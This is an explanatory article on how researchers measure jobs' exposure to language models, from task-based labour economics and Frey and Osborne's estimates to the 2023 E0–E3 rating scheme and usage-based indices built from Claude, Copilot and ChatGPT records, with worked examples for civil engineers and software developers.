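# Which technical degrees and skills resist AI automation, and how job exposure to language models is measured

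## What it means for a job to be exposed to AI

Occupational exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which AI could do, or greatly speed up, the tasks of a job. Researchers measure it by scoring several hundred occupations, mostly with data from the United States. A set of these scores is called an exposure index. Recent indices measure exposure to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text and computer code in response to written requests. Students usually see the scores indirectly, as rankings of degrees from safe to unsafe. To produce such a ranking, someone splits each job into tasks, judges what AI could do with each task, combines the judgements into a score for the job, and averages the scores of the jobs that a degree's graduates take.

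A high exposure score means that a job's work overlaps with what AI can do. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics last updated in August 2026, a high score is not a forecast of employment or wages, and it does not measure how likely employers are to adopt AI or how many workers AI will replace.

### Work as a bundle of tasks

The practice of breaking jobs into tasks comes from labour economics. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tried to explain why demand for college graduates had risen as computers spread. They took what they called a "machine's-eye" view of work, treating it as a series of tasks such as moving an object, doing a calculation, passing on information or resolving a discrepancy. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013)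 defines a task as a unit of work that produces output, and a skill as a worker's capability for performing tasks. For example, calculating the load on a beam is a task that draws on skill in structural mechanics. Exposure indices mostly score tasks, whereas degrees teach skills, which is one reason to be careful when using the indices to compare degrees.

Autor and colleagues called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, such as watching the temperature on a steel finishing line. In nonroutine tasks people succeed without being able to state the rules. They borrowed the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave as examples driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque. Their model of production is short:

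Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R and L_N are the amounts of routine and nonroutine labour, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers are in the same bracket as routine labour because they can replace it one for one, so as computers get cheaper, firms buy more C and pay for less L_R. Nonroutine labour is outside the bracket, and nothing in the model replaces it. An extra hour of nonroutine labour adds more output as the bracket grows. If β is one half, for example, making the bracket four times as large doubles the output that hour adds. A job that mixes the two kinds of work therefore changes when computers arrive, but doesn't necessarily disappear.

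The evidence came from job descriptions matched to census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, routine work made up a shrinking share of labour and nonroutine analytic and interactive work a growing share. The shift was concentrated in the industries that were computerising fastest. The model could account for an estimated 60 percent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes inside occupations whose names had stayed the same, which is a strong reason to examine the tasks within a job, not just its title.

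The task view is still in use, but its original line between routine and nonroutine tasks no longer matches what computers can do. In 2003, city driving was given as an example of something computers could not do, and Google announced self-driving cars seven years later. Very few programs in 2003 could solve novel problems or form a persuasive argument, but language models now do both without anyone writing down the rules.

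### What a task list contains

Most exposure indices take their descriptions of work from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's public database of occupations. It profiles more than 900 occupations and contains over 19,000 task statements. It also groups these tasks into broader activities, with 41 at the most general level. Its compilers gather information from workers in those jobs, occupational experts, analysts and job advertisements, and release a new version every quarter.

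The O*NET entry for civil engineers lists 17 tasks. Some are desk work that a language model could plausibly help with, such as preparing public reports on bid proposals and environmental impact statements, or estimating the cost of materials and labour. Others take place on site, including inspecting a project against its design, testing whether soil will bear a foundation, and directing construction. Several fall between these two groups, such as computing load requirements or designing a structure with drafting software.

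Besides tasks, the entry for civil engineers contains other kinds of information, and different indices use different parts of it. The entry lists tools, from spreadsheets to AutoCAD Civil 3D, and abilities, with deductive reasoning at the top. A section on working conditions draws on a survey in which every civil engineer reported using e-mail daily, 76 percent reported having face-to-face discussions daily, and 43 percent said the consequences of an error would be extremely serious. The entry also gives median pay ($99,590 in 2024) and projected employment growth, which the department puts at 5 to 6 percent from 2024 to 2034.

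Some versions of an O*NET entry give each task an importance score. In *Mechanical Engineers*, reading blueprints and technical drawings scores 83 and writing performance requirements scores 57. These scores don't measure how much time a task takes. A very important task might fill only twenty minutes a week, so estimating how much of a job AI could take over also requires an assumption about the hours spent on each task.

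### One engineer and four terms

Suppose a civil engineer spends ten hours of a forty-hour week writing reports, and a language model could produce usable drafts that would take four hours to check and correct. The engineer's job is exposed to that extent, even if the firm has never bought the software, because exposure concerns what AI could do.

If the firm does buy the software, the engineer may use it to draft a report, then correct the figures, rewrite the conclusions and sign the result. This is augmentation, in which AI helps a person who keeps control of the task. If the software instead turns inspection data into a standard report and sends it to the client without an engineer working on it, that is automation, in which AI does the task in place of a person. The boundary depends partly on how finely one divides the work into tasks. Drafting by itself is automated in both cases, while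 producing a report is automated only in the second.

The effect of exposure also depends on whose job it is. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) quotes the economist Ajay Agrawal and his co-authors: "One worker's automation is another's augmentation." When AI drafts reports, the senior engineer who signs them gains an assistant, while the junior colleague who used to write the first drafts loses a task and perhaps the usual way of learning the work.

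Displacement means that people lose work because AI does part of the job and employers need fewer of them. In this case, the same exposure could lead to displacement or not, depending on how many projects the firm has. Ten such engineers save sixty hours a week in total, the equivalent of one and a half full-time jobs. If the number of projects stayed the same, the firm could let someone go, but if it rose by about 18 percent, perhaps because cheaper reports allowed lower bids, the firm would need all ten.

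Economists often use "displacement" to mean a machine taking over a task, not a worker losing a job. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, contrast this displacement effect with a reinstatement effect, the creation of new tasks at which people have the advantage. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* also describes a productivity effect, which raises demand for labour while displacement lowers it. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower employment growth of the preceding three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. An exposure score relates mainly to displacement and leaves out new tasks.

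### From scoring jobs to scoring tasks

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) produced the best-known estimate in this field, that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation. The estimate predates today's language models and comes from scoring whole jobs. Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, read job descriptions and labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable (1) or not (0). An occupation got a 1 only if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They then chose nine O*NET ratings of things machines did badly, including finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, and fitted a statistical model to predict the labels from the ratings. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable, including the 632 that nobody had labelled.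 The 47 percent of workers at high risk were in occupations with a probability above 0.7. Another 33 percent were in occupations below 0.3.

These results suggested little risk for technical graduates. Mechanical engineers scored 0.011, civil engineers 0.019, application software developers 0.042, and electrical engineers and physicists 0.1. Frey and Osborne attributed the low scores in engineering and science to the creative intelligence the work requires, and they found that risk fell steeply as pay and education rose. A student who chose software in 2013 because of its low score was relying on a judgement about the machines of that time. Steele and Cruz find that in the indices published since 2020, exposure instead rises with salary and job complexity.

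The paper that produced the 47 percent figure states, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." It left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. Many readers still took the figure as a forecast, a misreading the paper partly invited by also mentioning "perhaps a decade or two" and suggesting that the probabilities be treated as a rough timeline. *Oops* (2022), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, described the figure as an estimate of jobs that technology would probably eliminate within 20 years, and set out to compare it with what had happened to US jobs since.

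In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected to measuring automation risk by occupation. The 2013 ranking gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98 percent chance of automation, yet only 24 percent of them did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a 92 percent chance, but only 4 percent worked without either. Most people in these "high-risk" occupations spent some of their time on tasks that were hard to automate.

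So Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which workers reported what they did at work. For the American respondents, they estimated how the 2013 probabilities varied with those tasks and with characteristics such as education, income and firm size. They used the fitted relationship to predict a probability for each worker, so two people with the same job title could get different scores. Only 9 percent of US workers had a probability of 70 percent or higher. The average across 21 countries was also 9 percent, and national figures ranged from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

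The estimates of 47 and 9 percent conflict less than they seem to. Arntz and colleagues used the earlier probabilities as an input to their model rather than making new judgements of what machines could do. The 2013 scores cluster near the two ends of the scale, while the new ones lay closer to the middle, so far fewer passed the 70 percent threshold. Some of this difference is probably an artefact, since the fitted values of a regression usually vary less than the data that went into it. A later OECD paper, also based on tasks, shows how much the result depends on the threshold. According to The Economist's *A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation*, it put 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries at a risk of 70 percent or more, and another 32 percent between 50 and 70. A threshold of 50 percent would bring the total to 46 percent, close to the original 47.

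None of these percentages describes the AI of 2026. In Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets, say Oxford experts*, Frey and Osborne now say that generative AI has widened the scope of automation and will also make many jobs easier for people with lower skills. The dispute led to a lasting change in method. Researchers now commonly rate single tasks rather than whole occupations, for instance by whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, and then add up the ratings. But BLS notes that the five indices it combines all treat an occupation as a set of independent parts, so none of them accounts for a site inspection that delays everything else an engineer does.

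### Three meanings of "resistant"

People who call a degree resistant to AI may mean that its graduates go into jobs with low exposure. Exposure scores and data on which jobs the graduates take are enough to check this claim, which is the only one a ranking built from such scores can support.

They may instead mean that employment in those jobs holds up, whatever the exposure. Checking that requires counts of workers over several years and a way to separate the effect of AI from the effects of interest rates, public spending and other things that affect hiring. An occupation with low exposure can still shrink, for example because a government stops building roads.

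For a student, the most pressing sense in which a job can resist AI is that new graduates can still get hired. Total employment is a poor measure of this, because an occupation can stay the same size for years if experienced workers stay and firms hire few beginners. Measuring it requires data on people early in their careers. Steele and Cruz's review shows that the evidence on entry-level hiring is mixed so far.

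A degree can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Suppose cheaper reports bring the firm of ten civil engineers enough new projects to keep all ten busy. Their jobs are substantially exposed, but employment has held up. If the firm no longer needs the graduate it used to hire every year to write first drafts, however, the degree has become a worse way into the profession, even though nobody there has lost a job.

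## Scoring a job by what a language model could do

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) rated the tasks in O*NET by whether a language model could help a worker finish them in half the time. Their scores form a capability-based index, which is built from judgements of what AI could do rather than records of what people use it for. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) call the index the dominant benchmark and note that researchers still use the 2023 scores in employment studies in 2026. A comparison of degrees by AI exposure is therefore quite likely to rely on these ratings, directly or indirectly.

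### The half-time test

A task counts as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. Quality counts as equal if the recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped. Raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise who already has a laptop and the usual software for the job. Only time saved beyond what those tools save counts, so a task that older software has made quick may get a low rating.

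Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the 50 percent threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could picture it easily, and they set it high because they guessed that real time savings would fall short of the estimates. In their trial labelling, most tasks that met the threshold were ones where a model could do the core of the work or nearly all of it. Using a threshold loses information, because a task that AI shortens by 45 percent doesn't count at all, while one it shortens by 50 percent counts in full.

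Each task gets one of four labels:

- E0, no exposure: the model can't halve the time, or quality would fall. This includes work that needs hands, or a high degree of human interaction.
- E1, direct exposure: a chat window is enough. Typical cases are writing or editing text and code, translating, and summarising a document of medium length.
- E2, exposure through added software: the model alone isn't enough, but one can easily imagine a program built on top of it that would be. Such a program might look up current facts on the internet, search a company's own records, or handle documents of more than 2,000 words.
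- E3, exposure through images: the saving depends on reading or creating pictures, such as scanned pages.

The authors merged E3 into E2 for all their calculations, so "E2" below covers both.

The sample answers in the instructions show how much judgement this took. Repairing faulty products found during an inspection is E0 because more than half of the work must be done by hand. Applying theoretical expertise to create new technology, a task for computer scientists, is E1 because a model can learn the theory in training. That seems generous for a model of early 2023. Prescribing allergy medicine is E2 because a doctor still has to make the final decision, which has little to do with missing software. So E2 is somewhat mixed, containing both tasks that need better software and tasks where a model helps but a person must decide.

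### People and GPT-4 as raters

Nobody timed a worker with and without a language model. The labels are opinions, and they come from two kinds of rater.

The human raters were the authors and a group of contractors experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. They knew the models well but mostly didn't know the occupations, which the authors list as a basic weakness. To save effort, they mainly rated O*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", short descriptions that several occupations can share, and the authors then applied these ratings to the tasks. This caused some odd results, because a rater who saw only the activity could not tell which job it belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier cashing cheques at a counter and an online merchant e-mailing a receipt.

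The other rater was an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. It labelled every task together with its occupation. The authors had adjusted its instructions slightly so that its answers would better match a sample of human labels.

People and GPT-4 chose the same label for 65.6 percent of tasks. They agreed on whether a task had any exposure at all (E0 or not) for 82.1 percent of tasks, and on whether a chat window alone would be enough (E1 or not) for 80.8 percent. Much of the agreement on E1 could be chance, because each side gave that label to only about 15 percent of tasks, and two raters assigning that many labels at random would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.65 for any exposure but only 0.22 for direct exposure (E1). The two sides therefore broadly agreed about which tasks AI could speed up, but much less about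 which of them needed extra software. The authors regard neither set of labels as the truth and use the human one for their main results.

### From labels to a score

An occupation's score is a weighted share of its tasks. O*NET marks some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental, and in most of the calculations a core task counts twice as much as a supplemental one. If E1 and E2 stand for the weighted shares of tasks with those labels, the three scores are:

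α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

γ = E1 + E2

(The preprint uses the letter ζ for the third score, but later users of the data call it γ. The β here has nothing to do with the β in Autor and colleagues' production formula.)

Alpha is meant as a lower bound, the exposure that comes with a chat window alone. Gamma is an upper bound, which assumes that someone builds all the software raters could imagine. Beta is halfway between them, and the authors use it unless they say otherwise. It gives half credit to tasks that AI could speed up only after somebody has invested in building and installing a tool. The weight of one half is not based on any measurement, though national totals of exposed workers depend heavily on it.

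### The headline figures

The preprint's best-known results are that about 80 percent of US workers could have at least 10 percent of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19 percent could have at least half of their tasks affected. Both are β figures, so "half of their tasks" is a loose description. An occupation has a β of 0.5 if every task is E2, which means that software could speed up all of the work but a chat window alone could not speed up any of it. An occupation also has a β of 0.5 if half of its tasks are E1 and the rest are E0, in which case a chat window could speed up half of the work and software would not add to that.

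Under the other two scores, the share of workers in occupations where more than half of the tasks are exposed is 3 percent (α) or 49 percent (γ), based on the human labels. *Science* published a shorter version of *GPTs are GPTs* in 2024, and the corresponding figures in its abstract are roughly 1.8 percent of jobs with simple interfaces and just over 46 percent when current and likely future software is included. The 46 percent is higher than the preprint's 19 percent because it gives added software full credit instead of half. The preprint's own full-credit figure, 49 percent, was slightly higher than the one in *Science*.

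Human raters gave the average occupation an α of 0.14, a β of 0.30 and a γ of 0.46, so about 70 percent of the exposure they saw depended on tools beyond the chat window. GPT-4 gave the same average α but a higher γ, 0.55. Using γ, it rated 86 occupations as fully exposed, while the human raters gave that rating to 15.

For students, the breakdown by education matters more than the national totals. Occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree had an average β of 0.47 in the human ratings, compared with 0.20 for those that require a high school diploma, 0.10 for those that require no formal qualification, and 0.04 for those learned through an apprenticeship. Thirty-four occupations had no exposed tasks, including stonemasons, dishwashers and power line installers. A ranking of degrees therefore mostly compares jobs in the more exposed part of the labour market, so "low exposure"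 in such a ranking means low for a graduate job.

### Two jobs scored by hand

The tasks below illustrate the calculation. Six are from the O*NET list for civil engineers and six from the list for software developers, with wording slightly shortened from O*NET OnLine, the database's public website. The labels show how a reasonable rater might apply the 2023 instructions and are not the published ratings.

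| Civil engineer's task | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare or present public reports, such as bid proposals and environmental impact statements | E1 | Mostly drafting text from facts the engineer supplies |
| Estimate quantities and cost of materials, equipment or labour | E2 | Needs current prices and the project's own records |
| Compute load and grade requirements, water flow rates or material stress | E2 | Needs a link between the model and reliable calculation software |
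| Analyse survey reports, maps, drawings, blueprints or aerial photographs | E3 | Depends on reading images |
| Inspect project sites for progress, conformance to design and safety | E0 | Someone has to be on site |
| Test soils or materials for adequacy and strength | E0 | Needs samples, instruments and hands |

| Software developer's task | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Modify existing software to correct errors or improve performance | E1 | Editing code to a specification |
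| Develop or direct software testing, programming or documentation | E1 | Writing code and text |
| Prepare reports or correspondence on project specifications or status | E1 | Drafting from known facts |
| Analyse user needs and requirements to judge feasibility within time and cost limits | E2 | Needs the firm's records of past projects and costs |
| Store, retrieve and manipulate data to analyse system capabilities | E2 | Needs access to the firm's systems |
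| Confer with analysts, engineers and programmers to design systems | E0 | A high degree of human interaction |

Singulariki's *Civil Engineers* and Singulariki's *Software Developers*, two pages from a website that compiles public data on occupations, list all twelve as core tasks, so within each job they carry equal weight. The civil engineer has one E1 task out of six, three E2 tasks (counting the E3) and two E0 tasks:

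α = 1/6 = 0.17

β = (1 + 0.5 × 3)/6 = 0.42

γ = (1 + 3)/6 = 0.67

The developer has three E1 tasks, two E2 and one E0:

α = 3/6 = 0.50

β = (3 + 0.5 × 2)/6 = 0.67

γ = (3 + 2)/6 = 0.83

The developer's job is three times as exposed as the engineer's on α, but only a quarter more exposed on γ. Most of the difference is in the tasks a chatbot can do without extra software. If someone built the software that γ assumes, the engineer's desk work would be nearly as exposed as the developer's, and the remaining gap would come from the engineer's time on site.

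Several of these labels could reasonably be different. Few programs fit into 2,000 words, so a strict rater might label the first of the developer's tasks E2. That would lower α from 0.50 to 0.33 and β from 0.67 to 0.58, and leave γ unchanged. The engineer's report task includes presenting the report, perhaps at a public meeting, which a model can't do. The E2 label for the load calculation is fairly safe, because the published 2023 label is also E2, according to Singulariki's *Compute load and grade requirements, water flow rates, or material stress factors*. One doubtful label matters less in a full list of seventeen tasks than in a list of six, but it still matters, because a rater who is too strict about one desk task will probably be too strict about all tasks of that kind.

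### Weighting tasks by time

Equal weights imply that a civil engineer spends as many hours testing soil as writing reports. Distinguishing core from supplemental tasks does little to correct this, because most of a job's main tasks are core.

Eloundou and colleagues tried weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings and found no significant change in their results, possibly because the ratings vary little within a job. In the engineer example, the importance ratings Singulariki gives for the six tasks range only from 3.5 to 4.2 on a scale that ends at 5. Weighting by them would lower the engineer's β from 0.42 to about 0.40. Eloundou and colleagues also concede that ignoring importance produces some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers, presumably because a few minor desk tasks count for as much as cutting hair.

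The hours spent on each task make much more difference. The table below shows two hypothetical civil engineers and two hypothetical software developers, who each spend a forty-hour week entirely on the six tasks for their job. The hours, like the labels, are invented.

| Worker | E1 hours | E2 hours | E0 hours | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil engineer, equal weights | – | – | – | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
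| Civil engineer in a design office | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Civil engineer on a building site | 4 | 8 | 28 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Software developer, equal weights | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Junior developer, mostly coding | 30 | 4 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Senior developer, many meetings | 14 | 12 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

With the same labels, the β of a civil engineer now ranges from 0.20 to 0.60. The engineer in the design office has a higher β than the senior developer, the reverse of the order under equal weights. The developer still has the higher α, so the reversal depends on software that somebody would have to build. The junior developer has the highest α and β in the table, partly because of how the hours were chosen. Those hours are plausible, since firms often give beginners well-specified code to write and leave the meetings to senior staff.

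These scores don't measure how much of the week AI would save. AI would save at least half the time spent on each exposed task, so the labels imply a minimum saving. For the engineer in the design office, that minimum is five hours a week using only a chat window and nineteen if all the extra software existed. For the senior developer, the minimums are seven and thirteen hours. The true saving could be larger, either because AI does almost all of an exposed task or because it takes a third off the time for several unexposed tasks. Beta can't be converted into hours because it gives half credit to a saving that depends on whether a tool exists.

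In real indices, the difficulty is that O*NET publishes no hours. Mouchel and colleagues use time shares that Bouquet and Sheffi estimated from O*NET's survey, in which workers report whether a task is relevant to their job and how often they do it. The score for an occupation is then

ε = π₁β₁ + π₂β₂ + … + πₙβₙ

where βᵢ is the value of task i (1 for E1, one half for E2 or E3, 0 for E0), πᵢ is the estimated share of working time that goes on it, and the shares add up to 1. Anthropic's researchers, they report, instead asked Claude to estimate how long each task takes. Both methods are approximate. How often someone does a task is only a rough guide to how long it takes: checking a site diary and directing a crew can both be daily tasks, though one takes five minutes and the other all morning.

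Even perfect time shares would be averages for an occupation, combining design-office work with building-site work, and new graduates with people twenty years into the job. Arntz and colleagues made much the same objection to the 2013 estimates. A student who knows which branch of civil engineering they want to enter could get a better estimate than the published score by asking people in that branch how they spend their week.

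### The limits of the 2023 ratings

The raters judged a system that is now very old. When they did the labelling, ChatGPT and OpenAI's test site offered models from the GPT-3.5 family, the generation before GPT-4. The raters had to assume a model that worked only with text, took in at most 2,000 words of context, and knew nothing about the past year except what the user supplied. Much of what they labelled E2, such as looking up current facts or working through a long document, needed extra software only because of those limits.

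Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the instructions to fit the AI systems of 2026. Their raters, seven AI models that anyone can download, had to assume a chatbot that can browse the web, fill in forms, edit spreadsheets and use ordinary office programs through the worker's own login. Custom connections to a company's internal systems still counted as extra software. In 2023, GPT-4 had put 13.5 percent of tasks in E1 and 41.4 percent in E2 or E3. When the new raters also had recent news and research about AI to read, six of the seven put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 had, and all seven put only 12 to 24 percent in E2 or E3. Some of the tasks that left E2 and E3 moved to E1, and others moved to E0. Progress in AI can't be assumed to explain all of these changes, because the raters, the instructions and the background material changed at the same time.

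The civil engineer's cost estimate has plausibly moved from E2 to E1, because a chatbot that can look up prices and fill in a spreadsheet may well halve the time it takes. The engineer's α would then rise from 0.17 to 0.33 and β from 0.42 to 0.50. Gamma would stay at 0.67, because it already counts tasks that need extra software in full. Of the three 2023 scores, α is therefore the most likely to be out of date, and γ should stay the most accurate where the raters correctly predicted which tools would be built.

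A second limit is that the method treats a job as a list of separate tasks. Eloundou and colleagues say it is unclear how far one can break occupations down this way. A list may leave out tacit skills that every competent worker needs, and some tasks can't start until others have finished. They write that if the list poorly represents how people work, their exposure analysis "would largely be invalidated".

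Mouchel and colleagues deal with part of this problem. In the version of their index that uses background material, each rater had to split a task into two to five subtasks and base the label on the one that takes up most of the time. A task that involves writing a public report and presenting it can still be E1 if the writing takes a day and the presentation an hour, but it should be E0 if the engineer spends most of the time in hearings. The rule applies only within a single task, and the final score still adds up the tasks as though each could be done without waiting for another.

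Finally, the scores don't separate augmentation from automation. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact of either kind, so the report-writing task is E1 whether the engineer corrects and signs the model's draft or the firm sends it straight to the client. They also don't predict how soon anyone will adopt the technology.

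## Scoring a job by how people use AI

A usage-based index starts from chatbot companies' records of what people actually ask AI systems to do. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published summaries of its records since 2025 in a series of reports, the Anthropic Economic Index. Microsoft and OpenAI have each released a study of how people use their own products. Turning these requests into a score for a job takes several further judgements.

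### From a conversation to a task

Suppose an engineer pastes notes from a site visit into Claude and asks for a progress report. Anthropic has Claude answer the same questions about each conversation in a sample, including whether it was for work, education or personal use. Claude also matches the request to an O*NET task, in this case probably preparing reports, and classifies how the person and the model divided the work.

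Steele and Cruz list the five patterns that Anthropic uses for this last step. Three count as augmentation: asking Claude to check the user's work, asking it to explain something, and working with it on a draft over several rounds. The other two, in which Claude completes a task alone or with only small corrections from the user, count as automation. In August 2025, about 40 percent of requests in Claude's ordinary chat service were automation, compared with 70 percent of requests through its API (application programming interface), which lets a company's own software send work to Claude.

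The counts are very uneven. Steele and Cruz analysed about 1.9 million requests from one week that August. The 643 most common tasks averaged 1,829 requests each, while 15,229 of the 17,659 tasks had none. The median occupation accounted for less than 0.01 percent of requests and the largest for 14 percent. A job's share of requests is a poor measure of its exposure because it reflects who uses Claude more than how much of the job AI could do.

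### Anthropic's observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, turned the counts into a measure they call observed exposure. It counts the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up and that people already use Claude for at work, and it gives automated use more weight. They combined samples from August and November 2025. Mouchel and colleagues write out the formula, which in slightly different notation gives each task a score of

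rᵢ = gᵢ × fᵢ × aᵢ

Here gᵢ is 1 if the samples contain at least 100 work-related uses of task i, and 0 otherwise. The minimum protects users' privacy and screens out unreliable counts. It equals about 0.0025 percent of traffic, which implies a total of roughly four million conversations and API requests.

The term fᵢ is 1 if the task's beta rating from 2023 is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This excludes the tasks that the raters considered unexposed. Among the rest, a task that needed extra software in 2023 counts as much as one that needed only a chat window, so the disputed weight of one half has no effect here.

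The last term is the automation factor:

aᵢ = 0.5 + 0.5 × sᵢ

where sᵢ is the share of the task's use that is automated. A task that people only ever do together with Claude gets 0.5, and one they always hand over gets 1. The occupation's score is then an average weighted by time:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where wᵢ is Claude's estimate of the time that workers spend on task i. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, object that using a model for this adds another layer of opaque judgement.

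### One occupation by hand

The table applies the formula to the software developer's six tasks from the previous section, as if the senior developer's forty-hour week were typical of the whole occupation. The hours, uses and automated shares are invented, and the beta values follow from the illustrative labels given earlier.

| Task | Hours | Uses | Beta | Automated share | Task score | Hours × score |
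|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify existing software | 8 | 90,000 | 1 | 80% | 0.90 | 7.2 |
| Develop or direct testing, programming or documentation | 4 | 12,000 | 1 | 60% | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| Prepare reports or correspondence | 2 | 900 | 1 | 40% | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Analyse user needs and requirements | 7 | 250 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.60 | 4.2 |
| Store, retrieve and manipulate data | 5 | 60 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
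| Confer with analysts, engineers and programmers | 14 | 400 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 16, so observed exposure is 16/40 = 0.40. The same week has a beta of 0.50.

Two of the tasks score zero even though people use Claude for both. Storing and retrieving data has fewer than the required 100 uses. With forty more, it would score 0.75 and raise the occupation's score from 0.40 to 0.49. Conferring with colleagues has enough uses, perhaps from developers preparing for meetings, but scores zero because of its 2023 rating. Without the rule that excludes tasks with that rating, it would score 0.5, and the occupation would reach about 0.58. Ten times as many requests to modify software would not change the occupation's score, because that task is already above the minimum.

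The formula for observed exposure has no term for how often people do a task without AI. If a hundred people used Claude for a task that a million others still did by hand, the task would count as covered. An observed exposure of 0.40 therefore does not mean that Claude does 40 percent of the work. For the same reason, a task's score can't be read as the fraction of the task that Claude was handling, though Steele and Cruz suggest that reading.

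The automation factor probably matters less than the two thresholds. Mouchel and colleagues report that only 7.6 percent of tasks score above zero and that the mean task score is 0.067. If both figures describe the same tasks, the tasks that score above zero average nearly 0.9, close to the maximum. Massenkoff and McCrory tried other thresholds and weights and found that the ranking of jobs hardly changed. This supports the ranking more than it supports the scores themselves.

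### The most exposed jobs

Most jobs score close to zero. Observed exposure averages 0.08 across the 872 occupations that Steele and Cruz compare, with a standard deviation of 0.12 and a maximum of 0.73. Anthropic gives a slightly higher maximum, 75 percent for computer programmers, perhaps because Steele and Cruz had to match the scores to a different version of the occupational codes. Customer service representatives come second, mainly because of requests that companies send through the API, and data entry keyers come third. The Decoder reports the unrounded scores for the three as 74.5, 70.1 and 67.1 percent. Market research jobs also exceed 60 percent, and financial analysts are among the most exposed.

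At the other end, 30 percent of US workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and bartenders.

The programmers' score covers only one of the jobs open to a student considering computing. O*NET lists computer programmers separately from software developers, whose work includes more design and analysis. For computing and mathematical occupations as a group, Massenkoff and McCrory find that Claude covers 33 percent of tasks, while a language model could speed up 94 percent according to the 2023 ratings.

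They also compared observed exposure with the government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 points of observed exposure. The beta score on its own showed no such relationship. This supports the measure only modestly, because the relationship is slight and the projections are forecasts.

### Copilot and ChatGPT

Microsoft's AI applicability score comes from *Working with AI* by Tomlinson and colleagues (2025). It uses conversations, mostly from 2024, with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. According to BLS, the researchers matched the conversations to O*NET's intermediate work activities, which are broader than tasks, then linked the activities to tasks and added up the results for each occupation.

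Microsoft's score accounts for how often the model succeeded, and requires that it helped with or performed at least a moderate part of the activity. Observed exposure does neither, so a conversation counts towards the hundred uses even if Claude drafts only one paragraph of a long environmental impact statement, or drafts the whole statement badly. Microsoft's approach is better in this respect, and it also doesn't rely on the 2023 ratings to decide which tasks are feasible.

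Its weakness is that the activities are broad. Jobs that share an activity share the evidence about it, even if one worker does it at a desk and another on a building site. The researchers later had a model classify tasks as physical or not and included the result in the final score, which should remove some of the worst mismatches. BLS uses both companies' measures in its exposure categories, but warns that neither directly observes whether workers in a given occupation used AI on the job.

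OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, by Chatterji and colleagues, reports work use separately but only for O*NET's 41 most general activities, so it doesn't score occupations by itself. Steele and Cruz compared its results with the Claude data. Thinking creatively, working with computers and documenting information ranked high for both products. ChatGPT users also often asked for help getting information, interpreting it and making decisions, whereas teaching, consulting and advising ranked high for Claude. An index built from one company's records would miss some of what people do with the other's product.

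To get job scores from the ChatGPT figures, Steele and Cruz had to assume how much of each activity AI could automate, from 30 percent for the four most common activities down to 5 percent for the eighteen rarest. They then weighted the activities by their importance to each job. The resulting scores vary little between jobs, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.8 for the scores they built from Claude's task-level records. Nearly every job involves getting information and making decisions, so 41 broad categories are too few to reliably distinguish a physicist from an office manager.

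### What a zero means

More than nine tenths of tasks have an observed exposure of zero. A zero can mean that AI can't do the task, such as pruning a tree, or that it can but nobody uses it for that. The 2023 raters considered authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies fully exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory agree, but they found no sign of people using Claude for this task. They say people may use AI for less than it can do because of legal limits, the need for particular software and the time it takes a person to verify results.

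People may also be using AI tools that Anthropic's records don't cover. Mouchel and colleagues give the example of lawyers, who rely on specialised legal services. The same problem is likely in engineering wherever firms use AI built into their design software. The records even miss some use of Claude, because they cover only API traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, not requests sent through another company's cloud service.

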